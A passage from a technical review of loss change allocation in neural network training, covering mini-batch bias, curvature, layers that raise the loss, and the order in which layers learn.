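The expression for $b$ has the same last term. The interaction changes the loss by $\Delta_a^\top H_{ab}\Delta_b$, and each layer gets half of this change. This remains true when the curvature varies, if $H$ is a suitable weighted average of the Hessians along the step.

The halves are equal because both layers cover their distance at the same pace on a straight line. If $a$ moved first, $b$ would get the whole interaction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods for explaining predictions, describes this kind of disagreement as a result of too few assumptions rather than necessarily an error. But the choice can reorder layers. In this invented example, layers B and C have an interaction worth −0.06:

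| Treatment of the interaction | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C | Helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.03 | A, then B |
| Split equally, as in LCA | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.06 | B, then A |
| All given to C | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.09 | A, then C |

The choice of path within a step matters little when steps are short, but the steps in the 2019 runs were long by this standard. For CIFAR-ResNet with SGD, the curvature terms add up to about 12 times the fall in the loss. Lan and colleagues do not report how much of this came from interactions between layers. If a tenth did, splitting each interaction equally between the two layers involved would allocate about 1.2 times the run's net fall in loss. A small difference between two layers' allocations in such a run is therefore weak evidence that one contributed more.

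Reporting interactions separately would show how much the convention matters. Ruscio and colleagues do this for their two parts of the update. In one update of Pythia 410M, the interaction lowered the loss by 0.054 nats while the loss as a whole rose by 0.139. Such cases were rare. Only one of the 87 sampled updates whose integrals passed the checks had an interaction of at least 0.01 nats and at least a quarter of the loss change. These experiments include no comparable measurement for pairs of layers.

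### Credit from the batch that drove the update

Under plain SGD, every parameter appears to help if credit is assigned with the same mini-batch gradient that training used for the update, although this avoids calculating a separate gradient. If the true slope is $g$ and the sampling noise is $\varepsilon$, the parameter moves by $-\eta(g+\varepsilon)$. Multiplying this by the same noisy slope gives an estimated loss change of $-\eta(g+\varepsilon)^2$, which is never positive.

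In the earlier step with two parameters, the shortcut assigns −0.40 to $u$ and −0.10 to $v$, although the movement of $v$ raised the loss on the training set by 0.20. To first order, the shortcut divides up the change in the mini-batch loss rather than the change in the training-set loss.

Benzing (2020), in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, derives the size of the bias. Under plain SGD, the correct first-order credit is on average $-\eta g^2$, where $g$ is the true gradient, and the shortcut adds $-\eta$ times the variance of the gradient noise. If a parameter has a true gradient of 0.01 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the shortcut gives 101 times the correct credit on average. Curvature makes the first-order estimate err in the same direction.

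Momentum and Adam reduce the bias because most of each movement comes from earlier mini-batches, so a parameter can appear to raise the loss. But Benzing found that the bias still dominated the running totals of Synaptic Intelligence under Adam. He isolated it by multiplying each movement by the difference between two mini-batch gradients, which is only noise. On a continual-learning test with CIFAR images, penalties based on this noise gave an accuracy of 75.1 percent, compared with 74.4 for the original method and 72.5 for an unbiased version. These penalties work because the size of the noise tracks the Fisher information, so the success of Synaptic Intelligence is not evidence that its totals measure each parameter's contribution to the fall in the loss.

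*Affect and Effect* (2026) reports that smaller batches also inflated these totals in networks that classify emotions from recordings of brain activity. The correlation between the totals and the gradient variance was 0.94 on one dataset and 0.91 on another.

### A fresh sample at every step

The remedy is to assign credit with a second mini-batch, drawn independently of the one used for the update. Its noise is unrelated to the parameter movement, so the errors cancel on average. Benzing used this method for his unbiased version, and in the same year Zhu and colleagues applied it to LCA in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*. They drew a fresh batch at every update of a translation model and averaged the allocations over 15 updates. Training took about twice as long.

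To test the shortcut, Zhu and colleagues reduced the training data to 10,000 sentences, few enough to calculate the full gradient at every update. They then ranked the parts of the network by their share of the total allocation, once with the full gradient and once with the shortcut. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.905, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. If the model has the standard six encoder and six decoder layers, there are 15 parts: the twelve layers, two sets of word embeddings and an output matrix. In that case, the methods disagreed about the order of five of the 105 pairs.

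This evidence is good support for ranking large groups of parameters over a whole run, but much weaker support for fine detail. Averaging 15 batches reduces the noise only by a factor of about 4, so the sign of a single parameter's allocation at a single step remains unreliable. It also blurs any burst shorter than 15 updates. Zhu and colleagues also divide each group's allocation by its number of parameters, so a large group scores lower than a small one with the same total.

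The "exact" method in this test was itself a first-order estimate, calculated on all 10,000 sentences. The test therefore validates the sampling but doesn't measure the error from curvature. Combining a fresh batch with Simpson's rule would address both, but would require three extra gradients per update. All three must use the same batch, and the sum of the resulting allocations can then be compared with the change in the loss on that batch.

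Using a fixed evaluation set requires only two extra gradients per step, because neighbouring steps share an endpoint, but the allocation then describes the loss on that set alone, which matters when the set is small. Ruscio and colleagues replayed their runs on 32 texts and measured final results on 128. In three of six Qwen3 runs, one component of the loss rose on the 32 texts, although it fell on the 128 texts in all six.

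### Time and storage

Lan and colleagues used the full training set and stored an allocation for every parameter at every step. The times below are the time taken to compute the gradients for one training step on a single GPU of the period.

| Network (2019) | Parameters | Steps in the run | Time per step | Storage per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 84,060 | 880 | 0.4 s | 0.3 MB |
| MNIST-LeNet | 808,970 | 880 | 2.4 s | 3.5 MB |
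| CIFAR-ResNet | 273,066 | 5,000 | 18–20 s | 1.2 MB |
| CIFAR-AllCNN | 1,371,658 | 5,000 | 36–42 s | 6 MB |

At these rates, computing the gradients for one CIFAR-AllCNN run takes 50 to 58 hours on one processor, and the allocations take up about 30 GB. Lan and colleagues split the work across four processors.

The full calculation is infeasible for a large language model. If a model goes through its data once in 100,000 steps, a single gradient on all the data takes about as much compute as the entire training run, and the method needs at least one such gradient at every step. Storage is easier to manage. It takes about four bytes per parameter per step, or 4 GB per step for a model with a billion parameters. Summing by layer or head before saving reduces this to a few hundred numbers, but it prevents regrouping the parameters later.

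Recent work reduces the gradient computation needed for a related problem, tracing a prediction back to the training examples responsible for it. Methods for this usually need one or two extra passes over the training data. *Traceprop* (2026) avoids these passes by compressing and keeping the per-example gradients that training computes and then discards. Reusing a step's own gradients in this way for LCA would bring back the bias described above.

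The next mini-batch's gradient avoids that bias if its examples are new, because they had no influence on the step just taken. It requires no extra computation, since training already computes it at the end of that step. But it gives the slope there, so curvature causes an error in the opposite direction. In the valley with $\eta h=1.9$, the estimate would be a rise 18 times as large as the true fall.

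### When only spaced checkpoints exist

A researcher studying a finished model often has only checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at intervals during training. Integrating the gradient along a straight line between consecutive checkpoints still gives allocations that add up to the change in the loss. *Restoring without Forgetting* (2026) does this between two sets of parameters for an image-restoration network, approximating the integral with points sampled along the line. Sampling more points reduces the numerical error but cannot recover the path the parameters took during training.

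In the earlier example with $L=-xy$, using checkpoints only at the beginning and end would allocate −0.5 to each parameter, whichever moved first. We therefore couldn't use the allocations to tell which component changed first.

Widely spaced checkpoints also miss back-and-forth movement. In the CIFAR-ResNet run with SGD, Lan and colleagues found that a parameter reversed direction about every seven steps on average. Checkpoints 200 steps apart would skip almost 30 reversals, along with the decreases and increases in loss that went with them. A first-order estimate between distant checkpoints can still have a smaller total error than one at every step, because a parameter that swings across its valley and returns has a net movement near zero. If the parameter drifts steadily in one direction through constant curvature, checkpoints 20 steps apart make the total first-order error 20 times as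 large as checkpoints at every step.

In their 2025 adaptation of LCA, Kangaslahti and colleagues used spaced checkpoints and added an approximate second-order term. For a small model that learned addition, they describe calculating allocations every 20 steps but list an interval of 5 in their settings. For a language model with 40 million parameters, they used an interval of 200 steps in a run of 14,000, which gives 70 intervals. A burst within one interval could have lasted all 200 steps or just one. They name two main obstacles to using the method on larger models. One is the frequency of checkpoints, since wider spacing leaves less signal, and the other is the computation needed to calculate the directions along which they divide the loss.

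Rerunning part of the training can restore the missing steps if someone saved the optimizer's state and the data order along with the parameters. Ruscio and colleagues replayed runs of 128 updates this way and checked that the reconstructed parameters matched the originals. For a long run, replaying the interval around a suspected transition would be enough.

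## Parameters and layers that raise the loss

Lan and colleagues trained four image classifiers in 2019. MNIST-FC has three fully connected layers, with 100, 50 and 10 outputs. MNIST-LeNet has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by two fully connected layers. CIFAR-AllCNN has nine convolutional layers. CIFAR-ResNet is a 20-layer residual network. It has a convolutional layer, then nine blocks that each add their output to their input, then a fully connected layer that scores the ten classes.

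All SGD runs used a momentum of 0.9, except for one set of MNIST-FC runs without momentum. Lan and colleagues chose the learning rates by accuracy on held-out images and did not use weight decay, data augmentation or learning-rate decay. Learning-rate decay would have damped the oscillations that appear in most of these results.

### Almost half of the parameters hurt at each step

The table gives the percentage of parameters that helped at an average step, leaving out those with an allocation of exactly zero.

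| Network (2019) | SGD without momentum | SGD with momentum | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 53.7 | 57.8 | 55.8 |
| MNIST-LeNet | – | 54.0 | 51.8 |
| CIFAR-ResNet | – | 50.7 | 50.3 |
| CIFAR-AllCNN | – | 51.1 | 50.2 |

At an average step of training CIFAR-ResNet with SGD, about 138,300 parameters lowered the loss and 134,700 raised it. The share that lowered it was slightly higher in the earliest steps and close to half in every layer. Lan and colleagues also found no fixed group of parameters responsible for lowering the loss. Most parameters lowered it at about half of the steps and raised it at the other half.

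Oscillation accounts for part of this. Lan and colleagues plotted the parameters that lowered and raised the loss most in the last layer of CIFAR-ResNet between steps 50 and 200. Both oscillated across a valley whose floor shifted as other parameters changed. Such a parameter lowers the loss as it moves toward the floor, raises it as momentum carries it up the other side, and lowers it again after turning back. Over the 150 steps, their net contributions to the change in loss were only −0.0030 and +0.0034 nats.

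Rohin Shah, in the Alignment Newsletter, attributes the near-even split mainly to mini-batch noise. He guesses that most of an update computed from a small batch doesn't carry over to the full training set, so it is about as likely to raise the loss there as to lower it. A rough calculation supports this explanation. If the noise is normally distributed and a parameter's true slope is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, plain SGD moves the parameter in the right direction 54 percent of the time, close to the 53.7 percent for MNIST-FC without momentum.

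Noise is probably not the only cause, though. When Lan and colleagues raised the batch size for CIFAR-ResNet to 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, the share of helping parameters rose only to 56.2 percent. With other changes to the batch size, learning rate or momentum, the share stayed between 50.3 and 51.6 percent, as long as the network still trained well.

Counting the parameters that help and hurt is also a poor guide to the change in loss, because a few large allocations can outweigh thousands of small ones. The distribution of allocations is heavy-tailed, and its extreme values contributed about three times as much as they would have under a normal distribution.

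### Layers that hurt over a whole run

Every layer can lower the loss in total even if individual parameters raise it half the time. This happened in MNIST-FC and MNIST-LeNet with SGD. In CIFAR-ResNet with SGD, however, the first and last layers raised the loss in total, while every layer between them lowered it. Lan and colleagues found this pattern consistently over ten runs, with p-values below 0.0001. The first layer lowered the loss for the first few hundred steps and then raised it more and more.

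The last layer also raised the loss in a ResNet that Lan and colleagues trained on MNIST, so the images do not fully explain the effect. Several layers raised the loss in two networks modelled on VGG, an older convolutional design. In CIFAR-AllCNN, the last layer raised the loss with SGD, but no layer did with Adam. With Adam, the first layer of CIFAR-ResNet still raised the loss consistently, but the last two layers did so only in some runs.

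Lan and colleagues then tried to keep layers of CIFAR-ResNet from raising the loss. Freezing the first layer at its random starting values did not lower the final loss, because the other layers, especially the next two, then reduced the loss less. They also trained the first layer until its cumulative loss change was at its lowest and then froze it, to keep its early reduction in loss and avoid the later increase. That did not lower the final loss either. A tenfold smaller learning rate for the first layer barely changed any layer's allocation.

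By contrast, freezing the last layer at its starting values lowered the final loss on both training and test images (p below 0.001, over ten runs). The neighbouring layers again reduced the loss by less, but this shortfall was smaller than the last layer's positive allocation had been. Cutting the last layer's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 had much the same effect.

CIFAR-AllCNN is the counterexample. Its last layer also hurt with SGD, but freezing that layer made the final loss worse.

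### The phase-lag hypothesis

Lan and colleagues suggest that the last layer of CIFAR-ResNet raises the loss because it reacts slightly later than the other layers. As a parameter swings across a valley in the loss, the movements of other parameters reshape the valley. If the parameter climbs a steep wall that flattens before the parameter turns back, the loss falls less on the way down than it rose on the way up.

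To test this, they lowered the last layer's momentum so that it used more recent gradients, and kept the rest of the network at a momentum of 0.9. The last layer's average delay ranged from the usual nine steps down to zero, where a delay of $n$ steps corresponds to a momentum of $n/(n+1)$. Its allocation changed almost linearly with the delay, from raising the loss at nine steps to lowering it a lot at zero. As the delay shrank, the adjacent layers lowered the loss less and eventually raised it. According to the Alignment Newsletter's summary, the whole network's performance stayed the same.

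A short derivation, which is not part of the 2019 work, makes the effect of a delay explicit. Suppose the loss contains an interaction $cxy$ between two parameters that oscillate at the same rate, with $y$ behind $x$ by an angle $d$:

$$x=A\cos p,\qquad y=B\cos(p-d)$$

Over one full cycle, the allocation of $x$ is

$$\oint c\,y\,dx=-cAB\int_0^{2\pi}\cos(p-d)\,\sin p\,dp=-c\pi AB\sin d$$

and the allocation of $y$ is $+c\pi AB\sin d$. As in the earlier round trip with $L=-xy$, the loss ends where it started, but here $x$ gets credit for lowering it and $y$ gets blame for raising it. With $A=B=0.1$, $c=1$ and a lag of 30 degrees, each cycle shifts 0.0157 nats from one to the other. A hundred cycles would shift 1.57 nats. Any part of the loss that depends on $x$ alone adds nothing over a closed cycle, so the shift comes entirely from the interaction.

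The sign depends on $c$. If $c$ were −1, the delayed parameter would help and the other would hurt. A lag can therefore make a layer hurt, but the lag alone does not determine which layer. A layer can also hurt in this way without making the network worse.

As the momentum experiment reduced the last layer's delay, it probably also shortened that layer's steps. In the usual form of SGD with momentum, the current slope enters the running sum at full weight, so under a steady slope, a momentum of 0.9 makes the steps ten times as long as they would be without momentum. Lan and colleagues do not mention adjusting the learning rate to compensate.

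Their experiment with the smaller learning rate helps separate the effects of step length and delay. Under a steady slope, a learning rate of 0.01 with a momentum of 0.9 gives the same step length as a learning rate of 0.1 with no momentum. With momentum, the last layer's allocation was close to zero, the value for a frozen layer, but without it the layer lowered the loss a lot. Step length alone doesn't explain that difference, so the comparison favours the delay as the cause.

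Momentum also affects how much curvature training can tolerate. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, measured curvature along the mini-batch gradient. With momentum $\beta$ and learning rate $\eta$, it settled near $2(1-\beta)/\eta$ for small batches and near $2(1+\beta)/\eta$ for large ones. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, these levels are 2 and 38, compared with 20 without momentum. The small-batch level is 20 for both settings in the previous paragraph. If the same formula applies to a single layer, which Andreyev and colleagues did not test, the comparison still favours the delay.

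### Noise in a curved valley

Lan and colleagues rule out noise and the learning rate as explanations for a hurting layer. They argue that the mini-batch gradient is right on average, so the average update goes downhill on the training set. This holds to first order, but their allocations also include the effect of curvature. For one parameter with true slope $g$, curvature $h$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss change from a step of plain SGD is

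$$-\eta g^2+\tfrac12\eta^2h\,(g^2+\sigma^2)$$

With a learning rate of 0.1, a slope of 0.1, a curvature of 10 and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, the first term is −0.001 and the second is +0.013. A step therefore raises the loss by 0.012 on average, even though the gradient estimate is unbiased.

In *Suspicious Alignment of SGD*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for many parameters. They study a quadratic loss with a few directions of high curvature, called sharp directions, and many nearly flat ones. If their curvatures differ enough, then over a range of learning rates, movement along the sharp directions raises the expected loss while the rest of the movement lowers it.

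But noise in a fixed valley cannot keep adding to a parameter's total, because that total is just the parameter's height in the valley at the end minus its height at the start. Once the parameter jitters around the floor, the steps that raise the loss and the steps that lower it balance out. For a layer to keep raising the loss for thousands of steps, something else has to change between the climb and the descent, as in the phase-lag hypothesis. Noise and curvature therefore deserve more weight than the 2019 argument gave them, but they can produce a large positive total only if the valley changes.

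### Oscillation along sharp directions

Later research shows that real networks make many large movements that barely reduce the loss. In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained small networks on 5,000 images or 1,000 sentences. The gradient soon lay almost entirely along the few sharpest directions (ten in a task with ten classes). When they kept only the part of each update along those directions, the loss stopped falling and even rose slowly. The loss fell as well as it did under ordinary SGD when they removed that part and kept the small remainder.

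When training was stable, noise caused this concentration. It disappeared as soon as Song and colleagues switched to the gradient on the full training set, and it returned when they switched back. They use the loss $\tfrac12(1000x^2+y^2)$ to illustrate why a tiny displacement in a steep direction is enough to dominate the gradient. At $x=0.01$ and $y=0.5$, the slope is 10 for $x$ and 0.5 for $y$, although $x$ accounts for 0.05 of the loss and $y$ for 0.125.

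Oscillation along sharp directions also occurs without noise. Song and colleagues trained a transformer with momentum on full-batch gradients and measured its effective learning rate in the sharp directions, which is the movement down the slope divided by the size of the slope. It averaged 0.007 over the first 1,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.023. A negative value means the movement went uphill, raising the loss to first order. The wide spread around a small average suggests this happened often.

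*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes how the valley changes when full-batch training reaches the edge of stability. Once the rising curvature passes $2/\eta$, the parameters overshoot the floor by more at each step, and the loss goes up. At a distance $x$ from the floor, the gradient also contains the term $\tfrac12x^2\nabla S$, where $S$ is the highest curvature. Each step therefore also moves the parameters towards lower curvature, and this effect strengthens as the oscillation grows. Once the curvature is below $2/\eta$, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle can begin again.

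This cycle can make a layer raise the loss. *A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (2025) studies a two-layer network with three weights and the output $\alpha(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2)$, where $x_1$ is a large input unrelated to the target. When the loss is half the squared error, it contains the term $\tfrac12\lambda_1\alpha^2\beta_1^2$, where $\lambda_1$ is the variance of $x_1$. The first-layer weight $\beta_1$ therefore oscillates in a valley whose curvature, $\lambda_1\alpha^2$, depends on the second-layer weight $\alpha$.

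The next table shows the allocations from this term for one simplified cycle, in which only one weight moves at a time. The learning rate is 0.1, so the curvature limit is 20.

| Stage of the cycle | Allocation of $\beta_1$ (first layer) | Allocation of $\alpha$ (second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature 21: the swing grows from 0.01 to 0.1 | +0.1040 | 0 |
| Curvature falls from 21 to 19 | 0 | −0.0100 |
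| Curvature 19: the swing shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01 | −0.0941 | 0 |
| Curvature rises from 19 to 21 | 0 | +0.0001 |
| Whole cycle | +0.0099 | −0.0099 |

The first layer climbs at a curvature of 21 and descends at 19, so it is allocated a loss increase of 0.0099 nats per cycle. The second layer is allocated an equal decrease, and the loss ends each cycle where it started. The wall flattens as in the phase-lag hypothesis, but here the oscillation itself flattens it, and the effect requires neither noise nor momentum.

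Mini-batch training has a similar limit. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) reports that under SGD, curvature measured on mini-batches rises to $2/\eta$ and stays near that value. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) shows that gradient noise adds to the oscillation along the sharpest direction. Cycles like the one in the table could therefore have occurred in the 2019 runs, although noise would have made them less regular.

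The location of the sharpest direction is consistent with the behavior of CIFAR-ResNet's first layer. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) measured how much of the sharpest direction lay in each layer of several networks. In a ResNet-18 trained on full batches, the direction lay almost entirely in the first convolutional layer after the first few steps. They trace the oscillation to groups of unusual examples that pull the network in opposite directions. For instance, a blue background is evidence for "plane" in most images of planes but is misleading in images of birds. One step raises the probability of "plane" for every image with sky, and the next lowers it again. At each step, the loss rose on about half of the training examples.

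This evidence about the 2019 result is only circumstantial. Rosenfeld and Risteski used a larger ResNet and mostly trained without mini-batches, and neither they nor Lan and colleagues measured allocation and curvature by layer in the same run. The explanation also fits the last layer less well. Rosenfeld and Risteski expect high curvature to begin in the last layer but move to earlier layers early in training. That would match the last layer's high allocation in the first few steps, but not a positive total over the whole run. Since the last layer responded strongly to changes in its delay, the two layers may well raise the loss for different reasons.

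Curvature may also partly explain why Adam changes the pattern. In a small network that Rosenfeld and Risteski trained on 5,000 CIFAR images, SGD bounced between the walls of the valley, while Adam oscillated smoothly along one side. Still, the first layer of CIFAR-ResNet raised the loss with both optimizers.

In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah proposes an experiment that would help settle these questions. It starts with plain SGD and computes first-order allocations on the same mini-batch used for the update, so no allocation can be positive. Changing the optimizer, the first-order approximation or the mini-batch one at a time would show how much of a layer's positive total comes from momentum, curvature or noise.

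### Whether to freeze a hurting layer

A layer with a positive total may still have learned something useful, and freezing it may not lower the final loss, because freezing it changes the training path and the allocations of every other layer. In the three cases that Lan and colleagues report, freezing a layer with a positive total left the final loss unchanged for the first layer of CIFAR-ResNet, lowered it for the last layer of CIFAR-ResNet, and raised it for the last layer of CIFAR-AllCNN.

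Movement that raises the loss can also keep training stable. When Song and colleagues kept only the updates along sharp directions, the loss rose slowly but the curvature fell, and removing those updates made the curvature rise faster than under ordinary SGD. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removed the updates along sharp directions from the start of training. Networks that trained without diverging often matched or beat SGD in accuracy, but at larger learning rates the loss frequently diverged early. *DOME* (2025) proposes damping movement along sharp directions rather than removing it.

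The oscillation may also affect what the network learns. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) finds that the drift towards lower curvature affects some groups of examples more than others, depending on how their gradients align with the gradient of the curvature. A change that leaves the average loss the same could therefore alter which examples the network gets right.

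When a layer raises the loss, it is worth testing whether freezing it helps, by comparing final losses over several runs with and without the change. Freezing can be worthwhile even if it doesn't lower the loss, because it saves computation. A smaller learning rate for that layer is a milder alternative, and it worked about as well as freezing in the last layer of CIFAR-ResNet.

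## Whether layers learn together or in order

A layer's total allocation does not show when in the run the layer learned. That time can be defined in at least three ways: the step at which the layer's allocation is most negative, the point by which most of its cumulative allocation is complete, or the point after which its weights or outputs stop changing. Each definition can put the same layers in a different order, as in this invented run of 5,000 steps. Similarity compares a layer's output at the end of each interval with its output at the end of training, and a value of 1 means they match.

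| Steps | Allocation, layer A | Allocation, layer B | Similarity, A | Similarity, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,000 | −0.50 | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1,000–2,000 | −0.10 | −0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 2,000–3,000 | −0.10 | −0.15 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| 3,000–4,000 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 4,000–5,000 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Layer A peaks first, and its output is the first to pass a similarity of 0.9. But A reaches 90 percent of its total allocation only in the last 1,000 steps, while layer B does so before step 3,000. B's output then keeps changing until the end of training, although B has almost stopped lowering the loss.

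Such differences arise because allocation depends on the slope of the loss as well as on how far the weights move. A layer's output also depends on every layer below it, so a change in a lower layer's weights can change a higher layer's output even when the higher layer's own weights stay the same and its allocation is zero. Measures based on outputs therefore have some bottom-up order built in.

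The cumulative measure fails for a layer that increases the loss overall, such as the first layer of CIFAR-ResNet, because reaching 90 percent of its total loss change does not mark the end of its learning.

### Peaks on the same step

Lan and colleagues define a moment of learning as a step at which a layer lowers the loss more than on the step before or after. For each layer, they kept the 20 largest of these peaks. In MNIST-FC, 12 of the 20 fell on the same step in all three layers.

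Shared peaks are less surprising when the peaks are close together. If each layer's 20 peaks were spread at random over the run's 880 steps, all three layers would share about 0.01 peak steps on average. But the loss falls mostly at the beginning, and if all the peaks were within the same 50 steps, the layers would share about three by chance. A fair baseline must therefore keep each layer's peaks in roughly the same part of training.

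Lan and colleagues built such a baseline for a more detailed version of the test, in which they found the top 20 peaks separately for each of the ten digit classes. All three layers shared 9.4 peaks per class on average. When they shifted each layer's peaks at random by up to two steps in either direction, the average fell to 0.4 (p below 0.001).

With five equally likely shifts in the baseline, all three layers receive the same shift one time in 25, which leaves their peaks aligned. These cases alone contribute 9.4/25, or about 0.38, to the baseline. The other shifts created almost no new alignments, so the layers rarely peaked just one or two steps apart.

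The alignment in CIFAR-ResNet was weaker. In the first 400 steps, 6 to 10 layers peaked together on an average of 16.6 steps per class, and 11 or more on 5.8 steps. This network has 22 layers of weights, counting two small convolutions on its shortcut connections. If the layers peaked independently but all within the same 100 steps, we would expect 6 to 10 layers to peak together on about 27 steps by chance, and 11 or more on only about 0.2 steps. The 16.6 steps are therefore weak evidence of alignment, but the 5.8 are much more convincing.

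### What could align the peaks

Allocation is parameter movement times the gradient of the loss, so Lan and colleagues checked whether either factor alone could explain why the layers' allocation peaks align. The peaks in each layer's gradient followed a clearly different pattern from the peaks in allocation. Movement alone could not explain the peaks for separate classes either, because the parameters move the same way whichever class is used to compute the loss. The researchers concluded that the alignment comes from both movement and gradient.

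These controls leave room for a shared cause. Backpropagation, the procedure that calculates the slopes, starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, so every layer's gradient contains that error. A small example shows the effect. Let a model multiply an input of 1 by $a$, then $b$, then $c$, with half the squared error as its loss. Call the average error on the training set $e$ and the average error on the current mini-batch $e_B$. Under plain SGD, the first-order estimates are

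$$A_a\approx-\eta\,e\,e_B\,(bc)^2,\qquad A_b\approx-\eta\,e\,e_B\,(ac)^2,\qquad A_c\approx-\eta\,e\,e_B\,(ab)^2$$

The mini-batch error $e_B$ can change a lot from one step to the next while the weights barely change. If $e_B$ goes from −0.6 to −0.9, the allocations for all three layers grow by half and peak on the same step.

This explanation fits both controls. The evaluation gradient contains $e$ but not $e_B$, so its peaks don't have to match the peaks in allocation. The error on one class also scales the slopes for that class in every layer, so different classes can peak on different steps while the layers stay aligned. A real network has a separate error for every example and every output, which weakens the common factor but doesn't remove it.

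Step size could contribute too. The learning rate was constant in these runs, so it could not create peaks by itself, but a mini-batch with a large gradient makes every layer move further at once. With momentum, each step averages over several mini-batches, so any single one matters less. Oscillation along a sharp direction that spans several layers could then be another shared cause.

The shift baseline rules out the possibility that the layers' learning aligned only because they learned most in the same part of training. It doesn't show that one layer's learning triggers another's, and for the same reason simultaneous bursts are weak evidence that several components are involved in the same transition. Updating each layer from a different mini-batch would directly test whether the shared mini-batch explains the alignment. If the alignment mostly disappeared, the shared mini-batch was the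 main cause.

The Forward-Forward algorithm offers a partial comparison because each layer learns from its own objective, with no shared error travelling back from the output. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) measured when each layer reached a target accuracy and found that deeper layers took longer. The delay at a given depth was the same however many layers the network had. This fits the shared-error explanation, but accuracy measured over epochs (full passes through the data) is too coarse to reveal peaks at single steps.

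### Bottom-up convergence

Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) provided the best-known evidence that layers learn in order. In *SVCCA*, they compared each layer's outputs during training with its outputs at the end. For each layer, they recorded every neuron's response to a set of images and kept the directions that accounted for 99 percent of the variation. They then found the linear combinations of the earlier and final outputs that correlated most strongly, and averaged the correlations. A score of 1 means the two sets of outputs contain the same information up to a linear transformation. If training shifts scale from one layer to another, loss change can therefore be allocated to those layers without affecting the score.

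In a convolutional network and a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, layers closer to the input settled first, except among those nearest the output. Raghu and colleagues used this order in Freeze Training, which stops updating the layers one after another, starting from the input. In a ten-layer network, the third layer would stop updating after 30 percent of the run. The method saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

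This success suggests that the lower layers in these networks didn't need to keep changing later in training. This is consistent with the 2019 finding that freezing the first layer of CIFAR-ResNet at its best point left the final loss unchanged.

Chen, Yuille and Zhou (2023), in *Which Layer Is Learning Faster?*, also found that shallower layers converge faster. They attribute this to flatter minima, which make those layers' gradients steadier and more predictive. This explanation may not hold everywhere, since Rosenfeld and Risteski found that the sharpest direction in their ResNet-18 lay almost entirely in the first convolutional layer.

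*Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) points out that shallow layers may stop learning early either because they have reached their best state or because the gradient that reaches them has become too small to move them further. Loss change allocation can't distinguish these cases because it is close to zero in both.

Lower layers may still need the upper layers to learn well, even if they converge first. *Backward Feature Correction* (2020) compared training all layers together with training them one at a time from the bottom. In VGG and wide residual networks of ordinary width, layer-by-layer training stopped improving test accuracy after about three layers. According to the paper, a lower layer trained on its own overfits to complex signals, which training the higher layers would otherwise correct. Freeze Training avoids much of this problem because the upper layers train alongside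 the lower ones from the start.

### Order in transformers

The evidence from transformers depends even more on how learning is measured. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) studied Pythia models of 70 to 410 million parameters. It represents each layer with a dictionary of activations and compares the dictionary at each checkpoint with the final one. The first two layers reached their final state during the last third of training, and no other layer did so before the end.

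*Layer by Layer* (2025) also examined Pythia checkpoints but found that the earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase, while the middle layers changed most. It used summary measures of each layer's vectors, such as how varied they are within a prompt and how smoothly they change from token to token. These measures can stay constant while the vectors change, which may explain why the early layers seem to settle much sooner in this paper than in the dictionary comparison.

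Weights can also show a bottom-up order. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) tracked the cosine distance between the weights of a three-layer model and their final values over 400,000 steps. The token embeddings became usable first, and the deeper layers then changed faster. When the model started from weights trained on a smaller version of the task, the embeddings were usable almost immediately and the layers above began to adapt right away.

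Attention in the first layer can nevertheless be the last to change. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured how evenly attention spreads over earlier tokens in Pythia-160m, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even.

| Training step | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

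Layer 1 was still at 0.98 at step 1,000 and fell to 0.82 by step 4,000. Xiang also measured how quickly the trace of a prompt fades from a layer's vectors as the text continues, and layer 1 again changed later than the deeper layers.

These results are consistent with the dictionary comparison. Pythia trains for 143,000 steps, so the changes Xiang reported took place within the first 3 percent of training. The dictionary checkpoints were 10,000 steps apart, and the first came after those changes. The first layer may be the last to develop selective attention and still be among the first to reach its final state.

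Theory predicts that the order in which weights learn depends on their type as well as their depth. Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, trained a transformer with one attention head to detect whether a text contained a particular symbol. They measured how far the weight on that symbol exceeded the weights on all the others. This gap appeared in the output weights before the attention weights.

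The reason follows from their formula for the model. If symbol $i$ has output weight $\beta_i$ and receives a share $\gamma_i$ of the attention, the slope of the model's output with respect to the attention score of symbol $i$ is

$$\gamma_i\Bigl(\beta_i-\sum_j\beta_j\gamma_j\Bigr)$$

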